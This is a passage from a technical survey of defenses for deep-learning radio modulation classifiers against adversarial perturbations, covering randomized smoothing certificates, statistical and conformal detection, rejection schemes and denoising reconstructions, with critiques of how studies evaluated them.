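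The second case may not show how well the vote works against an adaptive attacker. A signal just on the wrong side of a flat decision boundary would get at least half of its votes for the wrong label. Twenty correct votes suggest that the noise-trained network classified the signal correctly even without the vote, perhaps because the attacker had computed the perturbation on the original network. Two examples are also too few to measure how often the method works.

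At 95% confidence, a unanimous vote of 20 copies shows only that p is at least 0.86, which certifies a radius of about 0.0011. The relative size of that radius depends on the signal's norm. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler's conversion between ε and PSR implies that an RML2016.10a example has a norm of about 0.1. If Kim and colleagues used the same scale, the radius corresponds to a PSR of −39 dB.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, combined the vote with a low-pass filter that removes the high-frequency part of a perturbation. The filter can go in either of two places:

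- If the receiver adds noise first and filters afterwards, the filter counts as part of f. The certified radius follows the usual formula.
- If the receiver filters first, it has to divide the radius by the filter's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the filter can stretch the distance between two signals. For a linear filter, this is its highest gain at any frequency.

An ordinary low-pass filter has a maximum gain of 1, and the worst perturbation lies inside the passband, so it goes through at full strength. Filtering first therefore leaves the formula's radius unchanged for the same votes, and can enlarge the certified radius only by making the votes more consistent.

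In Zhang and colleagues' tests with VT-CNN2, combining filtering with added noise raised accuracy by an average of about 19% under FGSM and 18% under PGD. The improvement persisted under stronger attacks, where adversarial training and noise training became much less effective. The filter improved the ratio of signal to perturbation by only 0.1 to 2.1 dB for ten of the 11 modulations, and for the eleventh, single-sideband AM, it removed more of the signal than of the perturbation. Wen and colleagues' filter had a similar effect until they designed an attack to pass through it. Zhang and colleagues describe no such attack, so their accuracy gains apply to an attacker who ignores the filter.

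The certificates do not depend on that assumption, but they cover only weak perturbations. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, and found the best balance between accuracy and robustness at σ = 0.001. The largest possible radius is then 0.0032, which is a PSR of about −30 dB for signals with a norm of 0.1. They also mention 0.01 and 0.02 as example radii, but certifying these would require a σ of at least 0.003 and 0.006, respectively.

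For signals with unit energy, the same radius of 0.0032 would be a PSR of −50 dB. Sahay and colleagues describe their examples from this dataset as having unit energy, so both scales appear in the literature. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) recommends that audio studies report the radius relative to the signal as well as the raw number, which radio studies also need to do.

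### How small the certified perturbations are

An example with convenient numbers shows why the guarantee covers so little. Take 128 complex samples with an average power of 1. The signal's energy is 128, and its length is √128 ≈ 11.3. Add noise with σ = 0.1 in each I and each Q value. The noise power is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, so the noisy copies have an SNR of 17 dB if the signal was clean. Suppose that 99% of the copies get the same label. Then

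R = 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23,

and the PSR is

10 log₁₀(0.23² / 128) ≈ −34 dB.

Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation halved VT-CNN2's accuracy at a PSR of −10 dB. That is 24 dB above the certified level, or more than 200 times the power. Some perturbations tailored to a single signal also exceed the certified level, such as the one at −30 dB that caused Flowers and colleagues' network to misclassify a 16QAM signal.

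Certifying robustness at −10 dB would require a radius of 3.6. If one label won 99% of the votes, σ would have to be about 1.5, making the added noise nearly five times as powerful as the signal. The network would have to give the same label 99 times out of 100 at an SNR of −7 dB, where modulation classifiers make many mistakes even without an attack.

The noise in this example has a typical length of 1.6 but protects only against perturbations up to 0.23 long, for the same reason that random noise is a weak attack.

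A perturbation larger than the certified radius may still fail, because the proof assumes the worst possible classifier. Researchers have to attack the real classifier to find out how much more it can withstand.

*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) tested smoothing on networks that recognize human activities from changes in a Wi-Fi channel, a different task from modulation classification. On one laboratory dataset, smoothing gave a certified accuracy of 82.1%, averaged over five kinds of network, with a mean radius of 0.59. Under a strong form of PGD at a PSR of −10 dB, the smoothed networks averaged 28.6% accuracy, compared with 36.3% for adversarial training.

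These two results are consistent because the attack was far outside the certified radius. Each input held 85,500 numbers. If the researchers scaled each number to a variance of 1 before adding the noise, a typical input had a norm of about 292, and a radius of 0.59 corresponds to a PSR of roughly −54 dB. On a second dataset, recorded in homes and offices, smoothing scored 22.5% under attack and adversarial training scored 9.0%, although neither would be good enough for use. The results also varied widely between networks.

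### What a guarantee at the receiver's input covers

The certificate depends only on the perturbation's energy at the point where the receiver adds its noise. It holds regardless of how the perturbation got there, whether the attacker knew the network, or whether the attack is universal or tailored to the signal. An attacker who corrects perfectly for the channel gains nothing as long as the received perturbation stays within the certified radius.

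An attacker can exceed the radius certified by randomized smoothing by moving closer to the receiver or using a stronger transmitter. The transmit power that the guarantee covers depends on the path loss between the attacker and the receiver, which the receiver usually does not know.

Many receivers scale each input to a fixed power before classifying it. If the receiver adds the smoothing noise after this step, the certified radius applies to the scaled input. A perturbation that raises the total power also causes the receiver to scale down the wanted signal, and this reduction counts toward the radius too.

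Rotations also count toward the limit, as they did with backdoor triggers, and the radius in the example covers a rotation of only 1.2 degrees. A transmitter that hides its modulation by rotating or delaying its own signal can easily exceed this radius without adding power.

A certificate also does not show whether an attack has already taken place. The receiver computes the radius around the signal it received, which may already include a perturbation. If the perturbation is shorter than this radius, the smoothed label is the same as it would have been without the attack. A stronger perturbation can push the signal far into the region of another modulation, where nearly all the noisy copies get the same wrong label, and the receiver then certifies that label with a large radius. Even without an attack, the certified label can be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that perturbations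 within the radius will not change it.

The certificate covers the network as trained, including any backdoor, so poisoned training data need a separate guarantee. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) extends smoothing to this case by treating training and classification as one procedure and randomizing its inputs. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

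The vote also takes time. A receiver using Zhang and colleagues' settings would have to run its network 10,000 times for each input, which may last only 128 microseconds. It could use fewer noisy copies of the input, as Kim and colleagues did, but then even a unanimous vote certifies a smaller radius.

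## Detecting, rejecting or cleaning perturbed signals

Adversarial training, ensembles and smoothing are meant to keep the label correct despite the perturbation. A receiver can also look for the perturbation itself, then raise an alarm, decline to label the signal, or try to remove the perturbation and classify what remains. All three responses rely on attacked signals looking different from ordinary ones. A burst of noise or an unfamiliar channel can also make a signal look different, and the consequences of mistaking either for an attack depend on the response.

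False alarms waste an operator's time, and they can easily outnumber real ones because attacks are rare. The detection network that Dong and colleagues place in front of their classifier recognized about 97% of unattacked signals as clean. At a million samples per second, a receiver collects about 7,800 inputs of 128 samples every second, so wrongly flagging the other 3% would cause about 230 false alarms per second. If one signal in 1,000 carried a perturbation and the network detected them all, only about 3% of the alarms would be real. In practice it would miss some, since it detected Carlini-Wagner attacks less reliably than projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks.

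When a detector wrongly rejects a signal, the receiver is left without a label. An eavesdropper can wait for the next signal, but a radio that senses the spectrum still has to decide whether to transmit. If it stays silent whenever the detector flags a signal, an attacker can keep it off the band by triggering the detector.

Cleaning alters every signal the receiver processes, even when there is no attack. A cleaning network learns from its training data what signals should look like, so it may distort a genuine signal that came through an unfamiliar channel.

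### Statistical tests on batches of signals

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, considered a jammer that looks for BPSK, which many protocols use for preambles and acknowledgements. The transmitter disguises its BPSK as another modulation. They tested two statistics that the jammer could use to detect the disguise.

The peak-to-average power ratio is the largest |x<sub>k</sub>|² in a signal divided by the average |x<sub>k</sub>|². Its typical values depend on the modulation, and a perturbation changes them. A channel that only scales and rotates the signal leaves the ratio unchanged, but echoes can alter it by adding delayed copies of the signal.

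The entropy of the classifier's scores p<sub>i</sub> is

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>.

It is zero when one modulation has a score of 1, and largest when all have equal scores. Clean signals mostly gave confident scores, while the attacked signals' scores were widely spread.

A single value is weak evidence of an attack, so Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller compared batches of signals with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. If both batches come from the same distribution, the test's p-value is the probability of a gap between their distribution curves at least as large as the one observed. They used strong BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16QAM signals from the 24-modulation RadioML dataset. A fast gradient sign (FGSM) attack with a perturbation limit of 0.1 lowered the classifier's accuracy from 99.88% to 48.15%. The table gives the p-values for comparing a clean batch with an attacked batch or with another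 clean batch.

| Modulation | Power ratio, 50 attacked | Power ratio, 50 clean | Power ratio, 200 attacked | Entropy, 50 attacked | Entropy, 50 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 0.00003 | 0.0044 | Below 0.00001 | Below 0.00001 | 0.67 |
| QPSK | 0.0004 | 0.24 | 0.00006 | Below 0.00001 | 0.36 |
| 8PSK | 0.00007 | 0.36 | Below 0.00001 | Below 0.00001 | 0.16 |
| 16QAM | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.014 | Below 0.00001 | 0.02 |

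These are single comparisons, and the study reports no false-alarm or detection rates. If the jammer raised an alarm whenever p fell below 0.01, the power ratio test would detect the attacks on the first three modulations but miss the one on 16QAM, even with 200 signals. It would also raise a false alarm on the clean BPSK batch. The entropy test would detect all four attacks without a false alarm.

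P-values for clean batches should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so values such as 0.16 are unremarkable. A threshold of 0.01 should cause a false alarm in about 1% of clean batches, provided ordinary signals still resemble the reference batch. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller instead read the p-value as the confidence that two batches share a distribution, and expect values near 1 for clean batches.

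The test conditions also helped the detector, because every signal in an attacked batch was perturbed. An attacker who perturbs only some signals would be harder to detect, as with the distance test for cooperative sensing. The researchers used one attack at one strength and did not transmit any signals. They expect the power ratio to survive transmission but do not claim this for entropy, since a new channel can also make the classifier uncertain. An attacker might avoid the spread in scores by pushing signals further past the decision boundary, until the network is confident in the wrong label.

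Detection can also conflict with other defenses. In *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training*, Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and colleagues (2019) trained an autoencoder to compress 2,048 input numbers to 256 and reconstruct the signal from them, and used the encoder's weights in a classifier. This reduced the damage from FGSM but made the attack harder to detect from the classifier's output scores. With 50 signals per batch, the p-values for an ordinary classifier were practically zero. With the pretrained classifier they were 0.02 for BPSK, 0.16 for QPSK and 0.50 for 8PSK, so an alarm threshold of 0.01 would have missed all three.

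### Giving several possible labels

*Conformal Shield* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) bases its alarm on conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of one. In its simplest form, the receiver computes −log p for the correct label of each held-out clean signal, where p is the classifier's score for that label. With 999 such signals and a permitted error of 10%, the cutoff is the 900th smallest value. For a new signal, the set contains every modulation whose −log p is at or below the cutoff. If the new signal comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the set includes the true modulation at least 90% of the time.

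An attack that spreads the classifier's scores should enlarge the set. Wen and colleagues used a more elaborate version with ten networks and found that the average set size grew clearly with perturbation power under PGD and Carlini-Wagner. Set size was a poor indicator under FGSM and at low power, so they added a measure that sums each modulation's values over a longer stretch of signal. This measure shifted noticeably even at a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −20 dB.

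They report no false-alarm rate for either measure. The test signals had a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 16 dB and included only modulations that the classifier recognized well. The attacker knew the classifier but did not try to keep the label sets small. An unfamiliar channel would also break the assumption behind the 90% guarantee, so an unusually large set does not prove an attack.

### Declining to classify

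In 2021, Zhang and colleagues gave VT-CNN2 the option of rejecting a signal:

1. The receiver runs the signal through the network and records ξ, the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. A support vector machine gives each modulation a score

 S(ξ) = Σ a<sub>i</sub> exp(−γ ‖ξ − ξ<sub>i</sub>‖²) + b,

 where the ξ<sub>i</sub> come from training signals, and the machine learns the weights a<sub>i</sub> and the constant b for each modulation.
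3. The receiver gives the label with the highest score if that score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise rejects the signal.

Far from all the training examples, the exponential terms approach zero and only b remains. Unfamiliar signals therefore tend to get low scores for every modulation, whether they were attacked or came through an unfamiliar channel. Zhang and colleagues used the last hidden layer because the effect of a perturbation grows as it passes through the network. Random noise of equal power changed that layer's output much less.

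Zhang and colleagues also changed how the network trains. Label smoothing lowers the target score for the correct modulation slightly below 1, which discourages extreme confidence. For a QPSK signal, for example, the target scores are 0.9091 for QPSK and 0.0091 for each of the other ten modulations. Noise augmentation adds Gaussian noise to the training signals. By a linear estimate, the average perturbation size needed to change the label was 0.00113 without the two changes and 0.00167 with them, which takes about 3.4 dB more power.

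The attacker in their tests knew the complete system and computed the fast gradient method (FGM) through both the network and the support vector machine. The attack succeeded only if a wrong label scored above the threshold. The table gives some of the results at an SNR of 10 dB and two perturbation-to-noise ratios (PNRs).

| Modulation | No defense, PNR −10 dB | With rejection, PNR −10 dB | No defense, PNR 0 dB | With rejection, PNR 0 dB |
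|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 64.41% | 65.51% | 0.18% | 6.96% |
| QPSK | 1.91% | 31.00% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| 8PSK | 1.23% | 54.35% | 0.00% | 5.94% |
| PAM4 | 86.33% | 82.85% | 36.97% | 46.23% |
| 64QAM | 12.67% | 59.05% | 0.35% | 34.44% |
| Single-sideband AM | 16.48% | 98.49% | 0.12% | 59.22% |

The defense helped greatly with some modulations, but it hardly helped with BPSK, and with PAM4 at the lower power it did slightly worse than no defense. The study gives no figures for 16QAM or wideband FM because it covers only modulations with a clean accuracy above 40%.

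### How to count rejected signals

Zhang and colleagues calculate the percentages "with rejection" by counting a rejected signal as an error when there is no attack and as a success when there is one. This suits an eavesdropper that mainly wants to avoid decoding with the wrong modulation. But a receiver that rejected everything would score 100% under attack, and rejecting a tenth of all signals at random would raise the undefended score for 8PSK at −10 dB from 1.23% to about 11%. Random rejection at that rate is a useful baseline because Zhang and colleagues' threshold rejected 10% of the clean signals that the system had classified correctly.

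Reporting the shares of correct labels, wrong labels and rejections separately is more informative than reporting a single accuracy figure. Suppose that out of 100 attacked signals, a receiver labels 20 correctly, labels 30 wrongly and rejects 50. Its accuracy is 70% if rejections count as successes and 20% if every signal needs a label. Of the labels it gives, 40% are correct. The same three shares for clean signals show how much the defense harms classification when there is no attack.

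A transmitter that is hiding its modulation from an eavesdropper succeeds if the eavesdropper rejects the signal. Tests that count rejection as a success for the defender therefore overstate the protection against such a transmitter. The transmitter may also need less power, because it doesn't have to produce a confident wrong label.

*A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* combines rejection with a form of adversarial training that gives each training signal its own limit on perturbation power. The limit rises only while the perturbation fails to change the predicted label, and signals with higher limits get smoother training labels. This version scored about 12 points higher than the earlier one against PGD computed through the complete system at a PNR of −10 dB, again counting rejections as successes.

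The classifier's accuracy on clean signals was 75.5% without the reject option and 78.7% with it. Rejecting signals could not have raised accuracy if rejections counted as errors, so either the support vector machine labeled signals better than the network did, or the study did not count rejected clean signals as errors.

### Attacks aimed at the detector

The same paper shows how much a detection result can depend on what the attacker targets. In 2021, Sahay, Love and Brinton had proposed an autoencoder that learns to reconstruct ordinary signals. The receiver rejects a signal if the autoencoder reconstructs it poorly, that is, if

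‖x − A(x)‖²

exceeds a threshold, where A(x) is the reconstruction. They computed their attacks on the classifier alone.

*A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* computes a new attack on both the classifier and the autoencoder. While the classifier is still correct, each PGD step increases the classifier's loss. When the classifier is wrong but the autoencoder would still reject the signal, each step reduces the autoencoder's reconstruction error instead. The attack stops when it succeeds against both or runs out of steps.

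The detector's accuracy under this attack was 10%. If this means that it detected 10% of attacked signals, it flagged them no more often than clean ones, because the researchers had set its threshold to reject 10% of clean signals.

Zhang and colleagues tested their 2025 transformer against an attack that also targets its detector. Alongside patches of the signal, the transformer processes two learned vectors, called tokens, that gather information from the patches. It uses one token to classify the modulation and the other to detect attacks. The network trains on clean and PGD-perturbed signals, with nine times as much weight on detection as on classification. The attacker perturbs the signal along the sum of two gradients, one that increases the classification loss and one that makes the detector more likely to label the signal clean.

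The detector caught 80% of signals attacked with PGD at a PNR of −10 dB and 68% at 0 dB. With FGM, it caught 85% and 89%. An attacker who is allowed more power can always use less, so raising the limit cannot make the best possible attack easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues scaled every perturbation to the full PNR, so the FGM results understate what an attacker could do at 0 dB.

Their overall accuracy combines 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked signals, and they don't report a separate false-alarm rate. An accuracy of 80% could mean 20% errors in each group, or no errors on attacked signals and 40% on clean ones. A receiver that is seldom attacked would raise false alarms on about 20% of its signals in the first case and about 40% in the second.

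### Replacing the signal with a generated one

In *Mixture GAN For Modulation Classification Resiliency Against Adversarial Attacks*, Shtaiwi, El Ouadrhiri and colleagues (2022) replace each received signal with an artificial one. They use generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to turn random numbers into realistic signals while a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. A single generator tended to leave out some modulations, so they trained a separate generator for each modulation.

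For a received signal r, the receiver searches for the generator G<sub>i</sub> and input numbers h that minimize

‖G<sub>i</sub>(h) − r‖²,

and passes the result to the classifier. The generators have seen only unperturbed signals, so their output should not contain the perturbation. The generator with the closest match already indicates the modulation, which makes the method much like a comparison with four signal models.

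In simulations with BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16QAM at an SNR of 30 dB, the classifier was about 99% accurate without an attack. With the defense, it was about 81% accurate under FGSM perturbations computed on a substitute network, and the defense raised accuracy on 8PSK from 9% to about 70%. The study does not report the perturbation's power or the defended system's accuracy on clean signals. Some of the remaining errors may come from the generators, which have to imitate signals carrying arbitrary messages. The attacker did not take the generators into account.

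### A denoiser trained by flow matching

*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* adapts an image generator called JiT (Just image Transformers) to radio signals. Its denoiser is a transformer with six layers that divides 1,024 IQ samples into 64 segments. The training signals contain receiver noise at an SNR of 10 dB but no adversarial perturbations. One training step works as follows:

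1. Take a training signal x, a random time t between 0 and 1, and Gaussian noise n.
2. Mix them into x<sub>t</sub> = t x + (1 − t) n, which is pure noise at t = 0 and the original signal at t = 1.
3. Let the network predict the original signal from x<sub>t</sub> and t. Call its prediction x̂.
4. Compute the true velocity v = (x − x<sub>t</sub>)/(1 − t), which is the rate at which the mixture changes from noise into signal, and the predicted velocity v̂ = (x̂ − x<sub>t</sub>)/(1 − t).
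5. Adjust the weights to reduce ‖v̂ − v‖².

This method is called flow matching because the network learns to match the velocity. The mixture x<sub>t</sub> cancels when one velocity is subtracted from the other, which leaves

‖v̂ − v‖² = ‖x̂ − x‖² / (1 − t)².

The network therefore learns to restore the original signal, with the most weight on lightly noised examples.

To classify a received signal, the receiver passes it through the denoiser once, with a fixed starting time and no added noise, and classifies the output. The paper calls this step projection because it assumes that ordinary signals lie on a thin surface in the space of all possible inputs and that a perturbation pushes them off it. A lower starting time corresponds to a noisier input, so the denoiser alters the signal more.

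At t = 0.85, the network was trained on signals at 85% of their amplitude plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. The defense supplies the signal at full amplitude, and the paper describes no rescaling. If the network corrects for the 15% reduction anyway, its output will be about 18% too strong. This may explain part of the loss of accuracy on clean signals, but no one has tested it.

The table gives accuracy for 24 modulations from RML2018.01A at four of the study's nine starting times. Limits apply to each entry of the perturbation.

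| Attack | t = 0.70 | t = 0.80 | t = 0.85 | t = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.69% | 53.50% | 70.00% | 80.39% |
| PGD, limit 0.1 | 38.97% | 44.97% | 42.30% | 37.89% |
| PGD, limit 0.2 | 36.70% | 38.63% | 37.10% | 34.07% |
| Momentum method, limit 0.2 | 28.83% | 25.77% | 22.83% | 19.17% |
| AutoAttack, limit 0.1 | 32.33% | 41.00% | 46.73% | 49.30% |
| AutoAttack, limit 0.2 | 27.17% | 34.67% | 37.83% | 37.43% |
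| DeepFool, 5 steps | 34.22% | 50.46% | 60.12% | 71.50% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 iterations | 36.33% | 46.67% | 61.25% | 70.67% |

At 0.70, the denoiser removes so much that accuracy is about 38% with or without the weaker PGD attack. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the same trade-off for images, where stronger cleaning improves robustness but lowers accuracy on unattacked images.

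The researchers chose 0.85 as a compromise for a receiver that doesn't know which attack to expect. Compared with 0.90, it gains 4.4 points under the weaker PGD attack but loses 10.4 points on clean signals. If all errors are equally harmful, 0.85 is better against that attack only when more than about 70% of signals are perturbed. For DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks, 0.90 is better on both perturbed and clean signals.

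### Comparison with adversarial training

The same classifier, fine-tuned on ten-step PGD with a limit of 0.16, was 30.16% accurate under the strongest DeepFool setting and 32.12% under the strongest Carlini-Wagner setting. The denoiser reached about 60% accuracy in both cases.

The denoiser's advantage was smaller under the other attacks. The paper reports relative improvements of at least 20.58% under PGD (6 or 7 percentage points) and at least 4.09% under the momentum method (about one point). On clean signals, the denoiser's accuracy was 70.00%, a relative improvement of 10.20%, which implies that the adversarially trained classifier was about 63.5% accurate. Training the denoiser took 1.21 hours on a graphics processor, while adversarial training took 14.68 hours.

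The comparison includes only one adversarially trained network. Maroto and colleagues found that strong training perturbations can harm a ResNet, so a lower perturbation limit during training might have made this baseline more accurate.

### Why the denoiser's adaptive robustness is unknown

An adaptive attacker would treat the denoiser and the classifier as one network. If D is the denoiser and C the classifier, the attacker needs the gradient of

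L(C(D(x)), y)

with respect to x. Software can compute it by running the backward pass through the classifier and then through the denoiser. Here D is a single pass through an ordinary network with no random noise, so this should be easier than attacking an image defense that adds fresh noise and runs many denoising steps. The paper describes no such attack.

Its results also suggest that the attacks targeted only the classifier. DeepFool has no power limit, so when applied to the denoiser and classifier together, it should eventually find a wrong label for nearly every signal, although five steps may be too few. When applied to the classifier alone, it stops so close to the decision boundary that even a small change by the denoiser can restore the correct label. This would explain why, at t = 0.85, accuracy under DeepFool was only about 10 points lower than without an attack.

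The AutoAttack results also suggest that the attacks did not include the denoiser. AutoAttack combines two improved forms of PGD with two other methods and counts a signal as correctly classified only if all four fail. At the same perturbation limit, it should therefore leave accuracy no higher than ordinary PGD does, apart from small variations. At t = 0.85, however, accuracy was higher under AutoAttack at all five limits, for example 46.73% compared with 42.30% at a limit of 0.1. A likely reason is that AutoAttack stops changing a signal once it has fooled the classifier, whereas PGD may keep increasing the loss and leave a perturbation that survives denoising better. If the attacks included the denoiser, these figures would suggest that AutoAttack was not working properly.

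The paper also tests a black-box attack called NES, which estimates gradients from the target's outputs. The attack could test the complete system if it queried the denoiser and classifier together, but the paper does not specify which outputs it used. The attack would also have only about 1,500 queries (30 trial perturbations in each of 50 steps) to find a good direction for changing 2,048 input numbers.

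Accuracy against an adaptive attacker can be no higher than the published figures, because the attacker could always send one of the perturbations already tested. The published figures don't show how much lower it could be. With a perturbation limit of 0.2, it could be close to the 37% reported under PGD, or close to zero, as He and colleagues' attacks on combined image defenses suggest.

This uncertainty also affects the comparison with adversarial training, because the paper does not specify which network's gradients produced the perturbations for the baseline. If the researchers used the adversarially trained network's own gradients, they tested the baseline against an attacker who knew the defense, but apparently did not do the same for the denoiser. If they used the original classifier's perturbations for both, they tested neither defense against a white-box attack.

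### Other recent reconstruction defenses

Dong and colleagues' 2025 method, which removes harmful samples before classification, has the same gap, because none of its attacks targets the complete system.

*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* describes two other reconstruction methods but not how their developers tested them. A 2026 framework by Hong, Song and colleagues reconstructs the input to recover the features and physical consistency of a clean signal. Collaborative VQMAE, a 2025 method by Zhang, Song and Wang, encodes the signal and replaces each part of the code with the nearest entry in a learned list, a step called vector quantization. When the attack is strong, errors in this step can carry over into the reconstructed signal.

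Quantization also makes an adaptive test harder to interpret. A small change to the input usually leaves the chosen entry the same, so the exact gradient through this step is zero almost everywhere, and an attack that follows it can fail even if a damaging perturbation exists. The defender faces the same problem when training the encoder, and usually solves it by computing gradients as if the quantization step passed its input through unchanged. An attacker can use the same approximation, so a convincing test of such a defense should include it.
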